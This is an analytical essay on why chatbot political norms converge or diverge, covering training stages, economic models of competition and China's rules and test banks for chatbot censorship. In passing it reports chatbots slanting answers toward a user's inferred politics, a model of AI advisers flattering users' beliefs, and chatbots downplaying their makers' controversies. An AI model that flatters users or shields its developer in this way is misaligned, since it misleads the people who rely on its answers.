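# Deliberate and Jurisdictional Differences in Chatbot Norms: Chinese Censorship, Grok and the United States Order Against "Woke AI"

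## What chatbot norms are and what would count as a split

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok use a large language model, a program whose billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) have been adjusted until it can continue a text plausibly. People ask these chatbots about abortion, Taiwan and the record of their government, and the answers follow patterns. A *norm* is a regular pattern in what a chatbot will say, decline to say or favour when the user has not asked for anything different. Endorsing a minimum wage nine times out of ten when someone simply asks about it is therefore evidence of a norm, but writing a socialist speech on request is not. A *refusal* is a response that declines to answer, either openly or with a stock phrase about changing the subject.

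Competing companies sell chatbots with rather similar norms. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that 66 models from five countries clustered together on a Swiss election questionnaire. Three pressures now work against this similarity. Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content in their chatbots' output. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, markets its chatbot Grok as an alternative to rivals that Musk considers politically biased. A United States order of July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

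### Four places to set a norm

*Pre-training* is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The model becomes likely to reproduce the views, framings and facts that are common in those documents. To change a norm at this stage, developers have to change the collection and repeat the longest and most expensive part of the work, so they rarely do it for one topic.

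Outsiders see very little of this stage, even for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run and retrain it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing pre-training. The 27 releases with open weights but little else met about five requirements on average. Only two of them adequately described which languages the training text was in, which makes it hard to know how much of a model's outlook comes from Chinese or English sources. Later releases often disclosed less. DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 6 to 3. A low score means the documentation is thin and is not evidence of what a developer included in the training text or left out.

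*Post-training* is the later stage, in which a developer shapes how the model answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) describe a common sequence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. The model first trains on pairs of instructions and good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on answers ranked from better to worse, and finally learns by trial and error, with a reward for correct output. A political norm can enter at any of these steps. The example answers may decline certain questions, or the people who rank answers may prefer a balanced tone. Some companies publish guidelines for the behaviour they want, but the examples and rankings mostly stay private.

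The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and can change without retraining the model. The operator is whoever runs the chatbot, often the developer but sometimes another business that has built a product on the model. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort, and the change applies from the next conversation. Users do not normally see the prompt, though some companies publish it and people sometimes get a chatbot to repeat it.

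A *filter* is a separate program outside the model that checks the user's message or the model's answer, and blocks or replaces it. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. Filters are easy to change. Their effects can be obvious, as when half an answer appears on the screen and then vanishes, but users can't see the rule behind the deletion.

According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), changes meant to make models less repetitive are cheap, immediate and open to anyone when made at the time of use, but slow, expensive and open only to developers when made in training. The same should hold for political norms, except that anyone with modest equipment can post-train an open-weight model. Fortier and colleagues did so with about a thousand examples and a small base model from Meta.

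Open weights also help a tester find out whether a norm comes from training or from the system prompt and filters, which run on the operator's machines and are not part of the download. If a model refuses a question on the company's website but answers it on a researcher's own computer, training is probably not the cause of the refusal. Publishing the weights also reduces the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can more easily remove the safeguards.

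Testers of a closed model have to guess why it refuses a question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 98% of Barmettler's questions about Swiss referendums when the German prompt contained only a short summary, and 13% when it contained the whole official booklet. Barmettler attributes the refusals to safety filters, but behavior learned in post-training could look the same from outside.

### Why rival chatbots resemble one another

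The usual explanation for why chatbots resemble one another is that developers build them in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It suggests three causes: all the large developers train on much of the same public internet, they use similar human feedback in post-training, and their models share a basic design. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives nearly the same list. Both lists are reasonable guesses made after the fact, and neither paper separates the causes by experiment.

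Fortier and colleagues used metaphors to try to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. They post-trained a base model on examples that showed only the form a metaphor should take and included none of the topics they meant to test. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model still used one image most often for each, and that preference must have come from pre-training. They then added a single odd example per topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They conclude that pre-training creates the sameness and post-training reveals or amplifies it.

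For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In the few models whose developers released intermediate versions, the largest single step towards such common answers came during supervised fine-tuning. Simple word counts do not explain the choices, because the favourite answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories.

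For political positions, by contrast, Barmettler considers post-training the most likely cause. Earlier studies had found that base models start near the political centre and move left during instruction training. Barmettler also argues that pre-training data cannot be the cause, since Chinese and Western models give similar answers to questions in German. That second argument looks weak, because one would expect similar answers if both groups of developers used the same German web pages. The shift between base and finished model is better evidence, and it is compatible with the metaphor experiment if pre-training supplies a range of likely answers and post-training selects among them.

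A determined developer can also depart from the stock. A model picked up an implausible image for time after Fortier and colleagues repeated the same example five to seven times. The model was small and the subject trivial, but the result suggests that deliberate post-training can make a model give an answer it would not otherwise tend to give.

Chatbots can also resemble each other because of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September.

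These are charges by competitors. Musk's statement is stronger evidence because it was an admission about his own company. He conceded in court that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

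So xAI has learned from products it has reason to differ from, and so have several Chinese developers, according to their rivals. It is unclear how much a model's norms are copied along with its skills. A developer that wants another model's coding ability doesn't need to ask it about elections, and Anthropic expects such copies to lose the original's safeguards.

The resemblance between models is limited, and its size depends on the measure. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study, answers from different models to the same open-ended request have an average similarity of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes this measure because two answers to one request share a topic, so they score as fairly similar even when their ideas differ. Some excess similarity remains under a stricter comparison. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional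 Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models say similar things in different words and that, on most measures, they did not become more alike between 2024 and 2026. The models were most similar in content, which matters more than wording for norms.

### What follows from the resemblance

Economists and computer scientists were worried about *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, before chatbots were common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents a model in which firms that all use the same ranking of job candidates can end up worse off as a group, even when nothing unexpected happens. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the concern to separate systems that share components and may therefore fail the same people.

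*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models differ enough from one another to avoid the problem. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

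The same researchers simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Part of that gap is harmless, since firms that judged merit well would also reject some of the same people. But being judged by a different model gives rejected applicants less of a second chance than one would expect from the number of models on sale.

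A political falsehood or an unwarranted refusal works the same way. A user who gets it from one chatbot can ask another, but if all chatbots share it, it reaches nearly everyone who uses one, and the second answer seems to confirm the first. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion". The argument is weaker when the shared norm is a good one, since few people would want one chatbot in five to explain how to make a nerve agent.

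### Split, shift of the centre, topic-specific restriction

Pressure on chatbot norms can have three results, which are easy to confuse in the figures that studies usually report. Describing them requires two quantities. The *shared centre* is the average position of the main chatbots on a given measure. The *spread* is how far individual chatbots lie from that centre, usually expressed as the standard deviation, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the centre.

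In a *shift of the centre*, most chatbots move in the same direction and the spread between them stays about the same. In a *split*, the spread grows and stays larger, leaving chatbots in separate groups across many topics. In a *topic-specific restriction*, chatbots differ on a limited set of subjects and give similar answers elsewhere.

Suppose a questionnaire places five invented models on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right).

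| Case | Positions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pressure | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 | 34 | 2.8 |
| All five move right by 10 | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 | 44 | 2.8 |
| Only the last two move | 30, 32, 34, 60, 62 | 43.6 | 14.3 |
| All five scatter | 24, 34, 44, 54, 64 | 44 | 14.1 |

The second and third rows have almost the same mean, so a ten-point move to the right in the average could reflect a change in tone across the whole industry or two companies moving away from the other three. In the third row, no model is near the average of 43.6. The standard deviation distinguishes these two cases, but it can't always distinguish two camps from a scatter. The models in the last row form no camps, yet their mean and standard deviation are nearly the same as the third row's. Establishing a split therefore requires checking the individual positions, then checking them again some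 months later, because an operator can reverse a change to a system prompt in an afternoon.

A single scale also hides differences between topics. Suppose two models always disagree on five of 100 questions, all five about one forbidden subject, and agree on the other 95. Their agreement is 95%, the same as if they had disagreed on five unrelated questions by chance, so the average hides their complete disagreement on that subject. The result also depends on which questions are in the test. A 20-question test that includes all five would give 75% agreement, and a test of only those five would give zero.

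Refusals make this harder because a refusal has no position on a left-right scale. Barmettler scored missing answers at the neutral midpoint of 50. That is defensible when few answers are missing, but it makes a model that refuses five sensitive questions look moderate on all five. A study meant to detect a topic-specific restriction therefore has to count refusals separately and report its results by topic.

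## What theories of competition and regulation predict

Economists have asked since the 1920s why rival sellers offer such similar goods. Legal scholars have asked why some governments' rules spread beyond those governments' jurisdiction. Their theories predict different things about chatbots, mostly because they assume different things about what customers want and how much a second version of a product costs.

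### Why two rivals crowd the middle

The economist Harold Hotelling (1929) imagined two shops on a street with buyers spread evenly along it. Each buyer goes to the shop where the price plus the cost of carrying the goods home is lower. Suppose the street is 100 metres long, both shops charge the same price, and they stand at 40 and 80 metres. Buyers divide at 60 metres, so the shop at 80 gets 40% of them. If it moved to 50 metres, it would get 55%, because it would keep everyone on its far side, who have no closer shop, and win some of its rival's customers. The rival can respond in the same way, and the moves stop only when both shops are in the middle. This is bad for buyers because some of them then have to walk 50 metres, whereas nobody would walk more than 25 if the shops stood at 25 and 75 metres.

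Distance in Hotelling's model can stand for other qualities, such as the sweetness of cider. He complained of an "excessive sameness" in furniture, churches and political parties. The Democrats of the time could move towards the Republican policy of high tariffs without much risk, because free-traders would still prefer them to the Republicans.

Anthony Downs applied the model to elections at length in 1957, and *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne, 1995) gives a precise version. Two candidates who care only about winning choose positions on a line, and every citizen votes for the nearer one. In the only stable outcome, both candidates stand at the median, the position with half the voters on either side. A losing candidate could tie by copying the other's position, so any stable outcome must be a tie. If the two tie anywhere other than at the median, either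 could win outright by moving there. This result doesn't require moderate voters, since an electorate split into two hostile camps also has a median.

If users chose chatbots only by how closely they matched their own politics, rival chatbots would have similar norms, near those of the median user. Developers serving different countries would cluster around different medians. This fits the clustering that Barmettler found, but not the cluster's location as well. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats perceive a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots. Americans are only some of the users, but these products do not seem to be at the American median. Similar training explains a shared position away from the median better than competition for users does.

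### What undoes the result

Hotelling's argument that shops crowd together fails when shops set their own prices, as they do in his model. Two shops side by side selling the same thing can win each other's customers by charging slightly less, so each keeps undercutting the other until the profit is gone. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the crowding principle is invalid. In a common corrected version of the model, where the cost of travel grows with the square of the distance, the shops move to opposite ends of the street because distance lets each charge more.

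Clustering also breaks down with a third seller. Hotelling expected a newcomer to join the cluster, but if shops stand at 49, 50 and 51 metres, the middle one gets only the buyers from a single metre of street. It would do better to move outside the other two, which would leave another shop in the middle. The economist John Kay notes that the three-party game has no stable outcome, and that sellers approach even spacing as their number grows. With half a dozen large developers, this version of the model predicts chatbots scattered along the line, not grouped into camps.

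Customers may also buy less, or nothing, from a distant shop, so a shop that moves towards the middle can lose some of its existing trade. Hotelling concluded that shops would then stay some distance apart, though not as far apart as would be best for buyers. Similarly, a person put off by a chatbot's politics can go back to a search engine, or use the chatbot only for spreadsheets.

### News slant: readers against owners

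Newspapers resemble chatbots more than shops do, because readers may dislike accurate news. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story by leaving things out. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another "Turnaround in Sight" without either printing anything false.

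Readers in the model also dislike heavy slant, so a paper does best with a mixture of the facts and what readers believe. If the data stand at 0, readers believe 10, and they care equally about confirmation and accuracy, the paper reports 5. What competition does depends on the readers:

- Readers who want only accuracy get it, from one paper or from two.
- If all readers share a belief, two papers slant towards it exactly as far as a single paper would. Competition lowers the price and leaves the slant alone.
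- If readers disagree, a single paper aims at the middle, provided that beliefs are not too far apart, and two papers separate.

If readers are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and again give equal weight to confirmation and accuracy, the two papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, points more extreme than any reader's belief. In this example, each paper can charge a price equal to the gap between their positions. While the gap is below 3, a paper that moves outward gains more from the higher price than it loses from having fewer readers.

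That mechanism depends on developers charging users. If a chatbot is free, its developer can't charge more for being different and competes only for users, so it again has a reason to move toward the middle. The prediction of two extreme camps therefore applies more naturally to subscriptions than to free services.

The model implies that chatbots would share a slant on topics where users agree, even when the users are wrong, and would differ on divisive topics. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2021) models a related effect on coverage, in which more competition leads outlets to provide relatively less information on issues of common interest and relatively more on issues that divide people.

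Mullainathan and Shleifer also suggest that a left-wing newcomer might push a moderate incumbent to the right. By the same reasoning, a right-leaning chatbot would push its rivals left. In Hotelling's two-seller model, where customers go to the nearest seller, the rival would instead move right to win users back. One can check both predictions against what developers did after Grok appeared.

Separation lets someone who reads both newspapers recover the facts, because each prints what the other omits, whereas two newspapers with the same slant omit the same things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends this kind of argument to AI. It considers a user who deals with several AI models whose aims all differ from the user's. If some weighted mixture of those aims comes close to the user's, competition can serve the user about as well as a single model with the right aims would.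 That condition is hard to meet if all the chatbots lean the same way. One variant assumes that the user picks a single model after observing how each will respond, but most people know less than that when they choose a chatbot.

*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) is the best-known test of whether readers or owners determine a newspaper's slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 *Congressional Record* for phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted how often 1,000 such phrases appeared in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of national daily circulation, and scored each paper by whether its language was closer to that of congressional Republicans or Democrats. They compared these scores with how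 each paper's home area had voted in 2004, who owned the paper, and where it sold well.

Within a state, readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in newspapers' slant. Owners explained about 4%, and their true share could be zero. The correlation in slant between newspapers with the same owner was 0.29, but it fell to 0.09 after accounting for local politics and the state, because owners tend to buy newspapers in similar places. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost the average newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, a rough estimate with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

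Newspapers may shape their readers' politics rather than reflect them. To account for this, Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the estimate using only the part of local politics that church attendance predicts, since a newspaper is unlikely to affect how often people go to church. The result was about the same.

This is good evidence that publishers follow their readers. It is weaker evidence for the two-camp prediction, because most of these newspapers had no local competitor and the estimates treat each as a monopoly. Readers and owners together also leave nearly three quarters of the variation within states unexplained.

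### When one government's rule becomes everyone's rule

A government's rules can change products sold outside its jurisdiction. Carmakers must meet California's strict standards to sell cars there, and building every car to those standards is often cheaper than running two production lines. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in the 1990s. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the European Union, whose rules on privacy, chemicals and food many companies follow worldwide.

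Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out when this happens. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a willingness to make them strict. The rules have to target something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Production also has to be *non-divisible*, meaning that separate versions for separate markets are illegal, technically difficult or too expensive. Companies then adopt the strict rule everywhere (the *de facto* effect), and may later lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors (the *de jure* effect).

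For chatbots, divisibility is the condition most in doubt. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that European transparency rules would spread little, since a developer could add a disclaimer only to conversations with European customers. It predicted more spread from requirements that force "early forking", where versions have to differ from pre-training onwards. It also argued that European rules were less likely to reach China this way, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad and those that did already sold separate products. That assumption is weaker now that Chinese open-weight models have users in many countries.

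A carmaker can meet California's strict standard and sell almost anywhere, but political rules for chatbots have no single strictest version that would satisfy everyone. A chatbot that repeats one government's position on a disputed territory may break another government's rules, or just annoy its users. One would therefore expect a demand for more balance to spread to more countries than a demand for a particular answer.

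### A decision rule for one developer

A simple invented example combines these ideas. A contract is worth G to a developer. Changing its single main model to meet the terms loses L elsewhere, for example because some users leave, while building a separate version costs V. The developer earns G − L by changing the main model, G − V by building a separate version, or nothing by declining the contract, and picks the option that earns the most.

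| G | L | V | Change main model | Build separate version | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | Change the main model |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Build a separate version |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Decline |

The size of the contract determines whether the developer complies, but not how, which depends on whether L or V is smaller. If most developers change their main models in the same direction, the shared centre shifts and people unconnected to the contract also get the new answers. If they build separate versions, ordinary users see no difference, and a survey of the public chatbots would miss the effect.

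V, the cost of a separate version of the chatbot, depends on how the developer implements the norm. It is close to zero if a few sentences in a system prompt satisfy the buyer. It is higher for post-training, because the developer has to test a second model and repeat the work for every release. A single contract would rarely justify separate pre-training.

Changing the main model may not take much extra work either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that each release can repeat post-training with new ratings and new rules, so a developer can include a political adjustment in an update it already planned. L then consists mainly of the reaction from people elsewhere.

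One model usually serves many countries, which tends to raise L. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that a partisan answer may have different consequences for a company under Chinese rules than for one under European rules. Users can also notice and quote a refusal. A slightly more balanced tone on taxes will lose few customers, but a refusal to discuss a famous massacre could become a news story. The rule thus suggests that companies will meet mild demands by changing their main models and conspicuous ones by making separate versions.

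The wording of a government's demand also affects L. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the United States guidance allows a slanted answer when the user asks for one. This lowers L, because a developer can make the default more neutral and still serve users who want an advocate.

Open weights can make separate versions cheaper, because a prompt or filter on the developer's own website doesn't restrict the copies people download. If the law requires the restriction to be in the model's parameters, the developer has to apply it to everyone or train two models.

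### How well the theories fit chatbots

Unlike a shop with one location or a newspaper with one edition, a chatbot can answer each user differently. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapts its answers to a user's inferred political orientation. A developer whose chatbot can do this has less reason to choose a position. Polarization could then appear between users of one chatbot while the default answers of rival chatbots stay similar.

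Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model this possibility. Their AI adviser has more information than the user and values both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it slants its advice towards what the user wants to believe. Users who expect the slant can correct for its direction, but still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. Users who underestimate it take too much of the advice at face value and become more polarized. The damage is greatest where people's political preferences conflict with what they already believe to be true, and smaller where the two agree. The usual worry about echo chambers is the reverse, that people are harmed most by advice that fits both.

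An experiment gives some reason to doubt the polarizing result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a chatbot that favoured participants' initial leanings still made their behaviour less polarized on average, perhaps because even a flattering answer can contain arguments the user hadn't considered.

Users may not want chatbots to confirm their views. *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of a large American study of perceived slant, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. If so, Mullainathan and Shleifer's case of accuracy-seeking readers applies, and competition would move chatbots together towards neutrality. But rating two answers in a survey is easy, and people might still keep using the chatbot that agrees with them.

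Politics probably has little to do with most people's choice of chatbot. Someone who wants help with code or a cover letter will put up with an irritating answer about tariffs. In the newspaper study, the wrong slant cost a large share of profit. If the wrong slant costs a chatbot developer very little, L is small and users put little pressure on the developer to move towards the political middle or away from it. Shared training methods, governments and owners then have more influence over the norms.

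The evidence that newspaper owners have little influence also applies poorly to chatbots. The 4% share is an average across hundreds of papers, whereas there are only a handful of large chatbots, so one owner with strong views can change the spread a great deal. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that owners may matter on subjects where their own interests are at stake, and in countries with a less free press. Newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law, for instance, covered it more favourably. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some chatbots similarly play down their own maker's controversies compared with those of other companies.

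An owner may also accept a loss for the sake of a political position, as Musk might with Grok. In the second row of the table, suppose the owner values having the main model express that position at 5. This offsets all but 1 of the loss of 6, so changing the main model is worth 9 to the owner, compared with 7 for a separate version. The developer therefore changes the model for everyone, whereas a company interested only in profit would have made a separate version.

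## What Chinese rules require of chatbots

China's main rules for chatbots are 24 short articles that took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains an English translation. The articles set broad duties, while technical standards supply the lists of risks, the test questions and the pass marks.

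### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that other laws already prohibit, including obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism, or harms the nation's image. Most countries have laws against some of these things, but a ban on harming the nation's image could cover ordinary criticism of the government. Other clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

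Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as the *producer* of what its service generates. A chatbot company has no separate author to blame, unlike a social network, which can point to the user who wrote a post. If the company discovers illegal content, article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities, so a single bad answer can lead to a change in post-training.

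Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't define that phrase, but regulators seem to read it broadly, given the number of filings.

Article 21 relies on the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, and sets no scale of fines of its own. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which would probably hurt a company with one main chatbot more than most fines. The worst cases can lead to criminal prosecution.

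### The company censors, the regulator audits

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this system as delegated enforcement. The government has long made internet companies responsible for removing posts from their own platforms, and the CAC monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Chatbot developers now work under the same arrangement. The developer decides which answers to prevent, tests its own model and reports the result. Article 19 requires it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank quoted by Pan and Xu, specialised CAC teams concentrated on whether models gave a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions.

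Neither of the two technical standards names an event, person or place that a chatbot must avoid, so each developer has to guess which questions about, say, the 1989 Tiananmen protests are dangerous. A developer risks losing its service if it permits too much, but only annoys some users if it forbids too much. If there were no other rule, the cautious choice would be to refuse anything that sounds political.

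### The test behind a filing

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, first published the details of the security assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it would have a hard time filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

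Both list the same 31 types of risk, in five groups:

- eight types of content that violate core socialist values, which follow article 4 closely
- nine types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region or health
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures, inaccuracy and unreliability, that matter in sensitive services such as medical advice

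Most of the list would be familiar to a safety team in California. The political restrictions are in the first group, which also includes several types that are not specific to China, such as terrorism and pornography.

A developer writes three banks of test questions and updates them, in most cases at least once a month. It then checks the model's responses to random samples from each bank. The pass marks are the same in both documents.

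| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The first bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer chooses the topics of the other 870 or more. At least 400 of the 2,000 must come from the core-values group. The should-refuse bank must have 20 questions for each of the same 17 types.

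The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standards define as the model's direct output before any further processing. A developer therefore can't pass by attaching a strict filter to an unrestricted model. A model can pass with forbidden content in 100 of 1,000 answers, but filters can then catch some of these before they reach users. If a filter caught nine in ten of these, about 1% of the answers users see would contain forbidden content.

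The standards also affect the other places where a developer can set a norm. Before using a source of data for pre-training or later stages of training, the developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Developers then filter all the remaining data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be clean, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be clean. For filtering, the developer keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each core-values risk, and updates it weekly. The service must also screen what users type. Under the 2024 document, a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day could lose access, but under the 2025 standard companies set and announce their own limit.

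The 2025 standard is looser than the 2024 document in a few other respects. Its main requirements no longer bar developers from training on information that Chinese law blocks online, or require them to check users' input so as to guide the model towards "positive" content. But the question banks must now cover every language the service supports. A developer whose chatbot works in English must therefore test it in English too, and can't meet the standard by restricting only the Chinese answers.

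The tests have a weakness, because the developer writes the questions and can also grade the answers. TC260-003 lets a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. The report can also conclude that the model only partly meets the requirements, provided it explains why. In a note to the 2025 standard, its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the government can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

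### Questions a chatbot must answer

The third bank counters the incentive to refuse too much. It must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects. Nine concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", meaning people whom the state honours for dying in its service. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused every question containing the word "China" would score perfectly on the second bank but fail the third. The main text of the 2025 standard also sets a general rule that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and that "all other questions shall be answered".

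Under the rules, the same subject can therefore include both questions a chatbot should answer and requests it should refuse. For example, it should explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a leaflet urging people to abolish it. To pass, a model has to distinguish between questions within a subject, which encourages topic-specific restrictions much narrower than "politics".

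A model can still meet the limit if it refuses every question on a subject. Suppose a developer includes the minimum of 20 history questions in a bank of 500, and its model refuses all 20 but answers everything else. Its refusal rate is 4%, so it would usually pass. If it also refused all 20 questions on ethnic groups, the rate would be 8% and it would almost certainly fail. The developer could also choose easy history questions, such as ones about the Tang dynasty, and leave out the twentieth century. A model can therefore pass even if it has a high refusal rate in outside tests built around censored events.

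As an exception, developers of chatbots built for one field can leave unrelated subjects out of the must-answer bank, but should then include them among the questions to refuse. A medical chatbot, for example, may decline to discuss Chinese history altogether.

A chatbot can answer a question without answering it fully. It has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image, and the safest way to do both is to give the official account. Unlike the refusal tests, accuracy has no numerical pass mark, and assessors instead review the developer's documents to see whether it has technical measures for improving accuracy. A developer that replaced refusals with official statements would improve its score on the third bank, even if users learned no more than before. Refusal counts can therefore capture only part of the rules' effect.

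### Filings and campaigns

The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains how to file a model. The developer applies to the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national CAC. If the filing succeeds, the CAC publishes the service's name and number. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration.

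| Date | Services filed nationally, total | Apps registered locally, total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given |
| August 2024 | 188 | not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two rows come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the totals for the end of 2024, including 238 services filed that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The latest count is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also requires apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

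The filing requirement has not kept companies out of the market, since the CAC accepted 133 services in September and October 2026 alone. The announcement omits the number of rejected or withdrawn applications, so we cannot tell from it how often the political test stops a model. There are also fewer independently built models than services, because one company can file several services and can post-train another company's model for its own.

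Between filings, the CAC runs campaigns against AI misuse. The 2025 campaign began in April and was planned to last three months. Its first phase concentrated on the sources of misuse, including unauthorised AI apps, according to Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025). By 20 June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content, as Jiang (2025) reports in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. According to the CAC's own account, which Pan and Xu quote, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 and DeepInsight improved their software for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

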